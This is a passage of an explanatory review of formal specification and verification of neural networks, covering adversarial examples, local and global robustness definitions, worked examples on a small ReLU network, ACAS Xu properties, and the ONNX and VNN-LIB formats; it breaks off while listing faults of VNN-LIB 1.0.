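# Formal specification of neural networks and adversarial examples as tests of their robustness

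## Networks, adversarial examples, testing and proof

A formal specification of a neural network states mathematically which outputs the network may give for which inputs. Each such statement is called a property. A single input that violates a property disproves it. The best-known inputs of this kind are adversarial examples, which someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Proving a property requires an argument that covers every input the property applies to. A program that tries to find such an argument is called a verifier.

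Practical interest in robustness comes from networks whose mistakes have serious consequences. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, mentions a car's vision system that misses a slightly vandalized stop sign, and a malware detector that might classify a malicious program as safe after a small change to the program's binary.

### A network as a function

A neural network is a function from a list of numbers to a list of numbers. A classifier for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, takes the 784 pixel intensities of a 28-by-28 image and returns ten scores, one per digit.

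The function is a stack of layers, with the output of each layer serving as the input to the next. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In the notation of *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a layer with weight matrix A, bias vector b and activation function f maps x to f(Ax + b). Without activation functions, the stack would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

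A classifier outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Bollig breaks ties by choosing the class with the lowest index. Many classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the answer.

A neural network's architecture consists of the number of layers and units, the connections between them and the activation functions. The architecture defines a family of functions, and the weights and biases determine which of them the network computes. People choose the architecture. A training algorithm then sets the weights to reduce the prediction error over a large collection of inputs paired with correct answers (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018, *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial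 Inputs*).

A network's architecture gives very little information about what the trained network computes. Bollig gives two example networks with the same architecture of two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. With one set of weights, the output is ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The last two terms always sum to x2, so the output is max(x1 − x2, 0) + x2, which is the larger of the two inputs. The other set contains weights like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and it is much less clear what that network computes. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. Someone who saw only those results might guess that it approximates the maximum.

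### Adversarial examples and distance

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". For every network and sample they tried, they constructed a nearly identical image that the network got wrong, although a good classifier should keep its answer when a change is too small to alter what the picture shows. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues published similar concurrent work on such attacks a little earlier in 2013. Szegedy's paper is still a common citation for the discovery, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

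Random noise of the same size does not have this effect. Szegedy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, caused no errors. Adversarial changes with a smaller average size, about 0.065 per pixel, made the classifier wrong on every image. So random sampling around a correctly classified image can miss failing inputs that are very close to it.

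The field has no agreed definition of "adversarial example". Goodfellow, who coined the term, prefers to define it broadly as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some clean original and whether or not the attempt succeeds. Formal work needs a narrower definition, because a formula can express that two inputs are close and that their classes differ, but not what an attacker intended. It therefore uses the term for an input that is within a stated distance of a correctly classified reference input but that the network classifies differently.

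The usual distance is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single input number:

‖x − x′‖∞ = max over i of |xi − x′i|

The inputs within distance ε of the reference input form its perturbation set. If the network takes two numbers as input, this set is a square of side 2ε centred on the reference. If the input is an image, all the pixel values may change at once, each independently by up to ε.

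Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified this choice by the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not react to changes that the file format would discard. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after a change of ε = 0.007 per pixel, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the image encoding after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers.

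Goodfellow's later measurements on MNIST give a different reason. He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s, and looked for the closest pair of images that show different digits. In the maximum norm they are 0.76 apart, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 recognisable as a 4. In Euclidean distance, the noisy 4 is 4.8 from the original, farther than the 2.83 between the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9. A Euclidean ball large enough to include the harmless noise could therefore also include a change of digit. This argument is about images, and for malware he would rather consider changes to the code that preserve what it does.

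### Testing and verification

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) distinguishes two ways of checking whether a model withstands adversarial examples. Testing means running the system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave under any of a wide range of conditions, including untried ones. Goodfellow and Papernot quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." An engineer who finds n failing inputs knows that there are at least n, but security requires knowing that there are at most n, which passed tests do not establish.

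Three tests suggested that Bollig's network with the untidy weights roughly computes the maximum of its two inputs. It fails a fourth test at (−3, −2), where all three ReLU units output 0 and the network returns its final bias, 0.07, although the larger input is −2. Its output cannot fall below 0.07 for any input, because ReLU units never output a negative number, the weights on the three units (0.24, 0.84 and 0.97) are positive, and the bias is 0.07. More tests would make this lower bound plausible but could not prove it.

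Testing had worked well enough in ordinary machine learning. If the test inputs and the later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the error rate on a held-out test set is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. An attacker can violate both conditions by choosing unusual inputs and, as Goodfellow notes, by sending a single successful input repeatedly. In an earlier essay, *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot write that a defender's model has to give good outputs for every possible input, while most models work well on only a very small part of the inputs they might encounter.

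It is easy to treat a test result as proof, and the 2017 essay on testing does so. It recommends CleverHans, a library of reference attacks, and claims that high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By the essay's own reasoning, this claim is too strong, because an attack that uses more computation may succeed where the library's attack failed. A year later, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot correctly claimed only that such a result shows that the defence overcame that standard implementation of the attack.

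Goodfellow and Papernot also wrote that "so far we only know how to test". That was a slight exaggeration even then, since their essay cites a 2010 verifier for networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units. It is well out of date now. Developers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Size is still a problem, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

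### The missing specification

A proof needs a statement to prove, and conventional software often has such a statement. Albarghouthi traces program verification back to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a routine computes the factorial. The factorial already had a mathematical definition, so Turing could check the routine against it.

Nobody has a comparable definition of "is a cat", which would have to be a formula over pixel values that is true of pictures of cats and false of everything else. Bollig remarks that if we could write such a formula, we would probably not need the network. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that a proper specification over inputs is no easier to write than a program that solves the task directly. People turn to learning precisely where they cannot state the rule, so more careful engineering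 would not have supplied the missing specification.

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) uses the example of a pedestrian detector, whose complete specification would have to account for distance, orientation, occlusion, natural variation in human shape and pose, and much else. It recommends settling for partial specifications, which are conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a detector to be correct. Some networks are easier to specify. For example, experts can write down at least some of the required behaviour of a network that steers aircraft away from collisions.

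*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) observes that networks learn from examples, often without any high-level requirements. Each label applies to one input, but it can be extended to inputs that are almost identical. If a person has labelled an image "cat", a very slightly different image also shows a cat, and nobody needs to check it. Goodfellow describes this as propagating labels from known points to nearby unknown ones. In his view, the maximum size of the change, ε, should be as large as it can be without changing the true class, whether or not a person could see the change, because the purpose is to check as much of the input space as possible.

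The resulting property, local robustness, holds when the network assigns the same class to every input in the perturbation set of one reference input. It can be stated with a reference input, a distance and a value of ε, without defining what a cat is. Albarghouthi calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks and gives two reasons, that the property is generic and that the networks are fragile. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), research on formal verification of machine learning has still largely kept to a restricted class of properties, especially local robustness.

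Robustness is an imperfect substitute for a full specification, partly because it can only be required locally, around particular inputs. If a classifier had to keep its class under every change smaller than ε to every possible image, it would have to give the same answer to everything, because a long series of such changes can turn any image into any other, such as a 4 into a 9. That classifier would be perfectly robust, so robustness alone does not make the answers right. The reference input also needs a correct label, and the network has to agree with it.

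I think coverage is the more serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee about inputs in actual use. Goodfellow and Papernot noted that nobody can list all the points near which a classifier should keep its answer, because nobody can foresee all future inputs. Geng and colleagues considered the neighbourhoods of MNIST training images as a specification and found that they covered 0% of the test images. A provable neighbourhood has to stop short of the nearest adversarial example, and a new image of a digit can lie much further than that from its closest training image.

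### The example network

A network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes is small enough to work through by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y0 = 1
- y1 = h1 + h2

Here x1 and x2 are the inputs, h1 and h2 are the outputs of the hidden units, and y0 and y1 are the scores of class 0 and class 1. The score y0 is constant because its weights on both hidden units are 0 and its bias is 1.

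The reference input is (0, 0), and its correct class is 0. Both hidden units output 0 there, so the scores are 1 and 0 and the network answers correctly. How clearly it does so is a matter of the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With only two classes this is

margin = y0 − y1 = 1 − h1 − h2

which equals 1 at the reference input. A negative margin means a wrong answer. At a margin of exactly 0 the scores tie, and under Bollig's rule the tie goes to class 0.

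For the input (0.2, 0.1), the first hidden unit receives 0.2 + 0.1 and outputs h1 = 0.3, and the second receives 0.2 − 0.1 and outputs h2 = 0.1. The scores are y0 = 1 and y1 = 0.4, so the margin is 0.6 and the class is still 0. This input lies 0.2 from the reference input in the maximum norm, so the network has passed one test of local robustness for any ε of 0.2 or more. The square around (0, 0) contains infinitely many other inputs, whose margins are still unknown.

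## Writing the intended behaviour as a formula

Before anyone can prove that the example network answers 0 throughout a square around (0, 0), the claim has to become a formula. Most properties of networks fit the form

for every x in X: f(x) ∈ Y

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs that the property covers and Y is the set of allowed outputs. For the square with ε = 0.2, X contains all pairs (x1, x2) with both numbers between −0.2 and 0.2, and Y contains all pairs of scores with y0 ≥ y1. A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Verifiers usually take a description of such a counterexample as their input.

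This form is too narrow when the allowed output depends on the input. Bollig's network with the untidy weights seemed to approximate the larger of its two inputs, and no fixed set Y can express that. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the more general form from program verification, with a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on input and output together:

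for all x and y = f(x): P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)

For the maximum, Q could be |y − max(x1, x2)| ≤ 0.5. The network's first three test results satisfy this condition, but the fourth, at (−3, −2), is a counterexample.

Robustness can also be described through its failures. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, define a failure at an input x as the existence of another input x* that meets three constraints:

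- Admissibility: x* belongs to the set of inputs that the adversary may use.
- Distance: x* is close enough to x, for example μ(x, x*) ≤ α for some distance function μ.
- Target behaviour: the network's behaviour at x* differs from its behaviour at x in the way the adversary wants, by at least an amount β.

A network is robust at x if no such x* exists. Stating the constraints separately makes it easier to compare attacks in the literature. In the 2013 experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, pixels had to stay between 0 and 1, the distance was Euclidean, and the target was one particular wrong class. Other researchers count an attack as successful if it produces any wrong class, or a sufficiently large value of the loss (the error measure that training reduces). Athalye and colleagues averaged the distance over transformations such as rotation, to find inputs that stay adversarial from many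 angles. Dreossi and colleagues point out that an attacker who accepts any wrong class has an easier search and is harder to defend against. A proof that rules out only one wrong class therefore establishes less than a proof that rules out all of them.

In the example network with ε = 0.51, the input (0.51, 0) meets all three constraints. It is a valid pair of numbers, it is 0.51 from the reference input, and its scores are 1 and 1.02, so the answer changes to class 1.

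### Four versions of local robustness

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, found that training methods that all aim for robustness correspond to different formulas, and compared four of these formulas. The table gives each formula's requirement for a reference input x̂ and the result for the example network at (0, 0).

| Property | Requirement for every x within ε of x̂ | Example network |
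|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score | Holds for ε up to 0.5 |
| Strong classification robustness, η = 0.52 | The correct class has a probability above η | Holds for ε up to about 0.46 |
| Standard robustness, δ = 1.1 | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | Holds for ε up to 0.55 |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖ | Holds for every ε if L = 2, and for no positive ε if L = 1.5 |

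Classification robustness means local robustness plus a correct answer at the reference input. The other properties have a second parameter, which someone has to choose.

The example results use the maximum norm for both inputs and scores. The score y0 is always 1, so only y1 = h1 + h2 can change. Depending on which hidden units are active, y1 equals 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2·x1. Its maximum inside the square is 2ε, reached at (ε, 0). At ε = 0.51 the scores therefore change by at most 1.02, so standard robustness with δ = 1.1 holds. Classification robustness fails because the margin can fall to −0.02.

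Conversely, at ε = 0.45 the score y1 stays at or below 0.9 and the class never changes, but standard robustness with δ = 0.5 fails. Neither property implies the other unless δ depends on the margin at the reference input.

Strong classification robustness is designed for training, which needs a quantity that changes gradually with the weights. The probability of the correct class, which softmax computes from the scores, changes this way, whereas the highest-scoring class changes abruptly. If η is above 0.5, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness, since no other class can then have a higher probability. The converse is false, as the example shows at ε = 0.48. The smallest margin there is 0.04, which gives class 0 a probability of 0.51. The network therefore classifies every input within ε correctly, but the probability falls below the required 0.52.

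Lipschitz robustness similarly implies standard robustness with δ = ε·L. Casadio and colleagues add that some models satisfy standard robustness but not Lipschitz robustness for any L. This is true of functions in general, which can jump or become infinitely steep. But a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it has a maximum slope and always satisfies Lipschitz robustness for some L, though that L may be too large to be useful.

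The difference between standard and classification robustness matters most for ambiguous inputs. Casadio and colleagues imagine a digit to which a network gives a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small change to the image raises this to 91%, classification robustness still holds, even though the network has become far more confident without good reason. If the change lowers it to 49% and the answer becomes 9, classification robustness fails, even though the probability moved by only two percentage points. They conclude that it is best to avoid classification robustness, because it assumes that every reference input is well away from the boundary between classes.

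Their own measurements show a drawback of this advice. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images with ε = 0.1. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness with δ = 10 on 100% of the images, but classification robustness on only 34%. For about two thirds of the images, they therefore had a proof that the scores stay within 10 of their original values, but no proof that the class is right. A system that acts only on the class, such as a braking system that reacts to "stop sign", needs the proof about the class.

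None of the networks Casadio and colleagues tested satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image. This is partly due to the parameters they chose. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the scores could move by at most 1, a tenth of what the test of standard robustness allowed. They also consider L the hardest parameter to interpret, because few people could say what it means for class probabilities to change at most twice as much as pixels.

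A small mistake in such a parameter can completely change a property. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks networks that steer a drone, and bounds the change in their output by L/ε. It correctly describes this property as weaker than Lipschitz robustness, which for ε below 1 would imply the tighter bound L·ε. For L = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bounds are 1000 and 0.1 respectively, and dividing by ε loosens the requirement as the perturbation set shrinks.

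### Robustness at every input

All four properties concern one reference input. A stronger property, the literal form of global robustness, requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to receive the same class. Only a classifier that gives every input the same class satisfies it, as the series of small changes from a 4 to a 9 showed.

In the example network, the property fails at the boundary between the two classes. Each input has a largest distance within which the class cannot change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to be certifiable, uses "certificate" for a radius that a program returns with an input and within which the class is guaranteed not to change. In the example, the largest possible radius is 0.5 at (0, 0), 0.3 at (0.2, 0.1) and 0.1 at (0.4, 0). It is 0 at (0.5, 0) because the scores tie there and inputs just beyond it, such as (0.501, 0),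 belong to class 1.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, repair the definition by adding an answer ⊥, meaning that the network gives no class. Under their definition, a network is globally robust if, for any two inputs within distance ε of each other, its answers are the same or at least one of them is ⊥. A strip of inputs labelled ⊥ now separates the classes.

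Their construction needs a number Ki for each class i, an upper bound on how much the score yi can change per unit of distance in the input. If j is the class with the highest score, the network computes one additional score:

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of yi + (Ki + Kj) · ε

The score y⊥ is the strongest competitor's score after a worst-case change within distance ε, in which class j loses as much as it can and the competitor gains as much as it can. If y⊥ is still below yj, no competitor can overtake class j, and the network returns j. Otherwise it returns ⊥. Using ε/2 in this formula is enough for global robustness at distance ε, because if two inputs at distance ε have different classes, the line between them crosses a boundary, and at least one of them is within ε/2 of the crossing.

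In the example network, K0 = 0 and K1 = 2. Global robustness at distance 0.1 requires using 0.05 in the formula, so the network returns ⊥ whenever y1 is between 0.9 and 1.1. Along the line x2 = 0, these inputs form a strip 0.1 wide, from x1 = 0.45 to x1 = 0.55.

A network that returns ⊥ for every input is also globally robust in this sense. Leino and colleagues therefore report the percentage of test inputs that receive the correct class and not ⊥. On MNIST, with a Euclidean radius of 1.58, this was 63%.

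Another repair leaves the network unchanged and applies the property only to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) defines the goal as finding the smallest confidence δ above which no permitted change alters the class. If the margin measures confidence and inputs may move by 0.1, this δ is 0.2 for class 0 of the example network, because y1 can rise by at most twice the distance the input moves. A variant forbids only some misclassifications, so a designer could tolerate a dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck.

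Global robustness is also achievable if the formula compares scores instead of classes. In the example network, the difference in y1 between any two inputs in the plane is at most twice the distance between them, so Lipschitz robustness with L = 2 holds globally. The class can still change at the boundary. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several incompatible definitions of global robustness and concludes that a precise one is still missing, so a claim that a network is "globally robust" means little without its formula.

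One input and its output are enough to disprove local robustness, but disproving any version of global robustness that compares two free inputs takes a pair of inputs, neither of which is wrong by itself. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Seshia and colleagues expect hyperproperties over pairs of inputs to be not much harder to check in theory, but a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once.

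### Requirements from the application

Some hyperproperties come from knowledge of the task. Monotonicity requires that a larger input never leads to a smaller output:

for all x, x′: x ⪯ x′ ⇒ f(x) ⪯ f(x′)

where ⪯ is a suitable ordering of inputs or outputs. Seshia and colleagues give the example of two loan applicants who differ only in income. If the network approves the one with the lower income, it should approve the other as well. In the example network, y1 is monotone in x1, because raising x1 never lowers either hidden unit. It is not monotone in x2. At x1 = 0 the score falls from 1 to 0 as x2 goes from −1 to 0, and then rises again.

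A simple fairness property also uses pairs of inputs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) require the same output for two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex or race. Other notions of fairness don't fit this pattern. Demographic parity compares the probability of an outcome between groups, so its formula has to include a distribution over people.

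Equivalence relates two networks f and g:

for every x in X: ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ

An engineer who wants to replace a network with a smaller one could use this property. Suppose the replacement for the example network computes y1 = ReLU(2·x1) with a single hidden unit. Inside the square with ε = 0.1, its score differs from the original's by at most 0.1, but at (0, 5) the original gives 5 and the replacement gives 0. Over the whole plane the difference has no limit, so whether the replacement is acceptable depends on the choice of X. Xie and colleagues tested pairs of separately trained networks over all possible inputs, with tolerances from 0.05 to 0.14, and found counterexamples every time. Training had not pushed the two networks in each pair to agree on inputs unlike the data.

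The best-known requirements that refer to neither a data point nor a second network come from aircraft collision avoidance. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented the verifier Reluplex and tested it on ten properties of 45 networks that could replace the large lookup tables in ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, by the same team in the same year, instead deals with small changes to correctly classified inputs.

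Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the direction θ in which it lies, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the two speeds. It returns scores for five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Unlike in the example network, the lowest score wins. One of the ten properties covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

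for every input with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960: the score of "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. A heading difference near π (about 3.14) means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. A pilot could judge whether this requirement is sensible without seeing any training data. The requirement covers a range of situations, including ones that no one recorded. It is only a partial specification, because it rules out one piece of advice but leaves open which turn the network should recommend.

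Nobody can write such a formula over the pixels of a camera image. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the complete system instead. For example, an automatic emergency brake must keep the car more than some distance Δ from every obstacle whenever the car is moving. This requirement is precise without mentioning pixels, and it makes some misclassifications matter more than others. However, it is difficult to turn into a requirement on the network alone. Earlier work by some of the same researchers used the system requirement to limit where to search for harmful inputs, but did not derive a specification for the network.

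Their survey includes other kinds of specification: assumptions about the distribution of inputs, properties over time for networks with memory, goals for test coverage, and properties of the training algorithm itself. Many of these need probabilities or sequences of states, which the form "for every x in X: f(x) ∈ Y" doesn't provide.

### Stating meaning and not distance

For perception, one option is to measure similarity between scenes rather than images. Seshia and colleagues describe a scene by features such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and assume a procedure R that renders a scene s as an image R(s). Semantic robustness then requires similar answers for the images of any two similar scenes. This would cover a slight movement of a pedestrian, even though it may change thousands of pixels by large amounts. The approach requires a renderer that produces realistic images and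 that a verifier can handle, as well as agreement about which scenes count as similar. Seshia and colleagues called work on this approach very preliminary.

Xie and colleagues replace the missing definition with a second neural network. To require that a car brakes for stop signs, they train a specification network g to recognise stop signs and then state:

for every image x: g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

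where f is the network that controls the car. A verifier can translate both networks into constraints, so it needs little new machinery. Xie and colleagues implemented the idea on top of Marabou and ran 2,200 verification tasks on small networks for digits and German traffic signs.

One of Xie and colleagues' properties required the tested network to answer with class c whenever a specification network recognised class c. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied it. For the digit networks, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, when it timed out. Xie and colleagues suspected that the low resolution of the images, 16 by 16 pixels, made the property easier to satisfy, so the difference doesn't show that the traffic-sign networks were good.

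Specification networks are more clearly useful for excluding meaningless counterexamples. When Xie and colleagues checked a property over all inputs, the counterexamples were often random noise, and they could not find one that resembled the dataset. They also checked the same property only on images that an autoencoder reproduced well. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it tends to do so badly for inputs unlike its training data. The counterexamples they show for this restricted property look like digits.

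A proof here establishes only that f agrees with g in the required way, and g can be wrong. The property doesn't cover a faded stop sign that g fails to recognise, and if g never outputs "yes", every controller satisfies the property. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to make shared errors less likely. This helps, but the definition of a stop sign still depends on a trained network.

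Geng and colleagues look for the specification inside the network they want to verify. Each ReLU unit is either active (positive) or inactive for a given input. A neural activation pattern lists some units that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run all training images of a 1 through the network and select the units that are active for at least 99% of them, or inactive for at least 99%. The property to verify is that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1.

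In the example network, the pattern "both hidden units inactive" holds for all inputs with x1 ≤ −|x2|. For these inputs y1 is 0, so the class is provably 0. A pattern can cover distant inputs and still miss ones near (0, 0). This region is an infinite wedge that contains (−100, 3), far beyond any useful square around (0, 0), but it excludes (0.2, 0.1), which activates both units and also belongs to class 0.

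Geng and colleagues were responding to the poor coverage of ordinary perturbation sets. They show a test image of a 1 whose closest training image is 0.5294 away in the maximum norm. An adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 is only 0.2 from that training image. The largest ε in the 2021 verifier competition was 0.05, well below the smallest distance between two MNIST images of the same digit.

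Marabou proved that every input that follows the 99% pattern is classified as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern, and no test image of another digit does. The 84% is for this digit only, although the paper's abstract presents it as if it applied to all of MNIST. Across all ten digits, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images (78%) follow the pattern for their own class. The looser pattern, which uses only the units that behave the same way for every training image of a 1, covers 1,124 of the 1,135 images, but it also admits eight test images of other digits. Even with ε = 0.2 added, Marabou still found counterexamples.

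Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with perturbation sets. They took seven competition cases with known adversarial examples and required the inputs to follow the 99% pattern as well. All seven cases then became provable at ε = 0.05, and six at ε = 0.3. The adversarial examples still exist, but they activate different units, so the new property does not cover them. The proof is therefore useful in practice only if the system checks the pattern at run time and treats every input outside it as unverified.

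### When the perturbation set misstates the intent

A perturbation set is supposed to contain only inputs with the same true class as the reference input, but nothing in the formula checks this. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes the network's decision boundary from the ground-truth boundary, where the correct label changes. Local robustness concerns only the network's boundary.

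Suppose the designers of the example network wanted class 1 whenever x1 is above 0.3. Classification robustness holds with ε = 0.45 around (0, 0), because the network outputs class 0 throughout the square. But the square contains (0.4, 0), where the correct class is 1, so a valid proof of robustness here also proves that the network misclassifies that point.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues produced such cases with real classifiers. They changed images slightly, so that people assigned a different class while the classifier kept its old answer. Some of these classifiers were provably robust to changes of that size. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made the classifiers worse on these inputs, because training for robustness also made them less sensitive to changes that alter the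 correct class.

The distances between real images limit ε even without new attacks. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is locally robust at two inputs and gives them different classes, the inputs must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, some input would lie in both perturbation sets and need both classes. The closest pair of different digits that Goodfellow measured in MNIST was 0.76 apart in the maximum norm, so no classifier can be both correct and locally robust at those two images if ε is 0.38 or more. A larger ε would therefore not solve the coverage problem, because the test image in the example of Geng and colleagues was 0.5294 from its nearest training image, which is more than 0.38.

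The same argument applies to the Euclidean radius of 1.58 at which Leino and colleagues reported 63%. Goodfellow's closest pair in Euclidean distance was 2.83 apart, so the limit for that pair is just below 1.42. No classifier can score 100% at radius 1.58 on a test set that contains both images, and one that came close would be insensitive to real differences between some digits.

Using one ε for all reference inputs also assumes that they are all equally far from the true boundary. A clearly written 4 can tolerate more change than one that is almost a 9. Each image could in principle have its own ε, but setting it would require knowing where the true class changes.

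The maximum norm also assumes that a change of a given size is equally significant in every input. This is reasonable for pixels, but in ACAS Xu a perturbation of 0.1 would be about an inch of distance and nearly six degrees of direction. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* converts the drone's state variables to a common scale before applying ε. This avoids mismatched units, but the choice of scale then becomes part of the specification.

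A perturbation set can also leave out inputs that should belong. If a sharp black-and-white image moves sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a person, but pixels along the edges change from 0 to 1, so the maximum-norm distance is 1, the largest possible. Seshia and colleagues treat such cases as semantic invariance, a separate property that requires the same answer for all shifted or scaled versions of an object. An attacker can use such a shift. For text, it is unclear even what counts as a small change. Geng and colleagues ask whether an image and its cropped version should count as similar, and whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should. The formula for local robustness does not determine either answer.

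## Describing the network and the requirement in machine-readable form

A verifier needs the network and the requirement as files, and at first almost every verifier had its own formats. Reluplex, for example, had the ten ACAS Xu properties written into its source code. In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) compared 13 verifiers and found little overlap between their formats. They mention DAVE, a promising benchmark that had been run only on Neurify because its properties existed only in that verifier's source code. VNN-COMP and most verifiers now use the same two formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the requirement.

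### The network as a graph of operations

ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, records a network as a graph. Under its specification, each node calls one operator, such as a matrix multiplication, and has named inputs and outputs. An edge connects two nodes when an output of one has the same name as an input of the other. The graph has no cycles, and the file lists every node after the nodes it depends on. Edges carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a shape and a number type, such as float32 (32-bit floating point). The file also stores the trained weights, as constant tensors.

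The example network needs three nodes:

| Operator | Input | Constants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemm | X | Weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), biases 0 and 0 | sums |
| Relu | sums | None | hidden |
| Gemm | hidden | Weights (0, 0) and (1, 1), biases 1 and 0 | Y |

Gemm stands for general matrix multiplication and can also add a bias. X and Y have shape [1,2], meaning one row of two numbers. For the input (0.2, 0.1), "sums" and "hidden" are both (0.3, 0.1) and Y is (1, 0.4), as in the calculation by hand.

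The file contains only the name "Gemm", so a reader has to look up what Gemm computes in the documentation of the operator set, whose version the file must state. *The CAISAR Platform* counted 193 operators in 2025. Verifiers have usually supported far fewer. In the comparison by Shriver and colleagues, Marabou accepted 12 and nnenum 15.

Parts of ONNX have a formal definition. A machine-readable schema determines the syntax of the file, and ONNX defines some operators as small graphs of simpler ones. But the simplest operators have no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition precise enough to use in a proof. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) finds that ONNX's definitions sometimes lack critical details.

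The three nodes above define an unambiguous function of real numbers, but ONNX deliberately leaves the method of computation open, so two programs may add the same products in a different order and round differently. The organisers of VNN-COMP therefore judged every counterexample by the output of one reference program, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

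A working group formed in 2024 to write a safety-related profile of ONNX, a subset with precisely defined operators. According to Roy, Antony and colleagues in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the group has not announced a release date. Eric Jenn presented the group's objectives and initial results in his talk *SONNX* at a 2026 conference.

An offshoot of the project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, illustrates the work involved. For each operator it covers, such as addition or the sigmoid function, it provides a description for human readers, an abstract mathematical definition in the verification language Why3, and a program that works on arrays in the form C uses. A proof shows that the program agrees with the abstract definition, and Why3 then generates C code from the program. The repository covers only some operators and specifies one complete model, a logistic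 regression, which is much simpler than the networks in the competition.

### Four faults of VNN-LIB 1.0

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the design of the first version of VNN-LIB. This version borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for solvers that look for values satisfying a list of constraints. Variables whose names begin with X stand for the network's inputs, and those beginning with Y stand for its outputs.

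Roy and colleagues find four faults in it:

- **Syntax.** Version 1.0 has no formal grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accept incompatible variants of the language.
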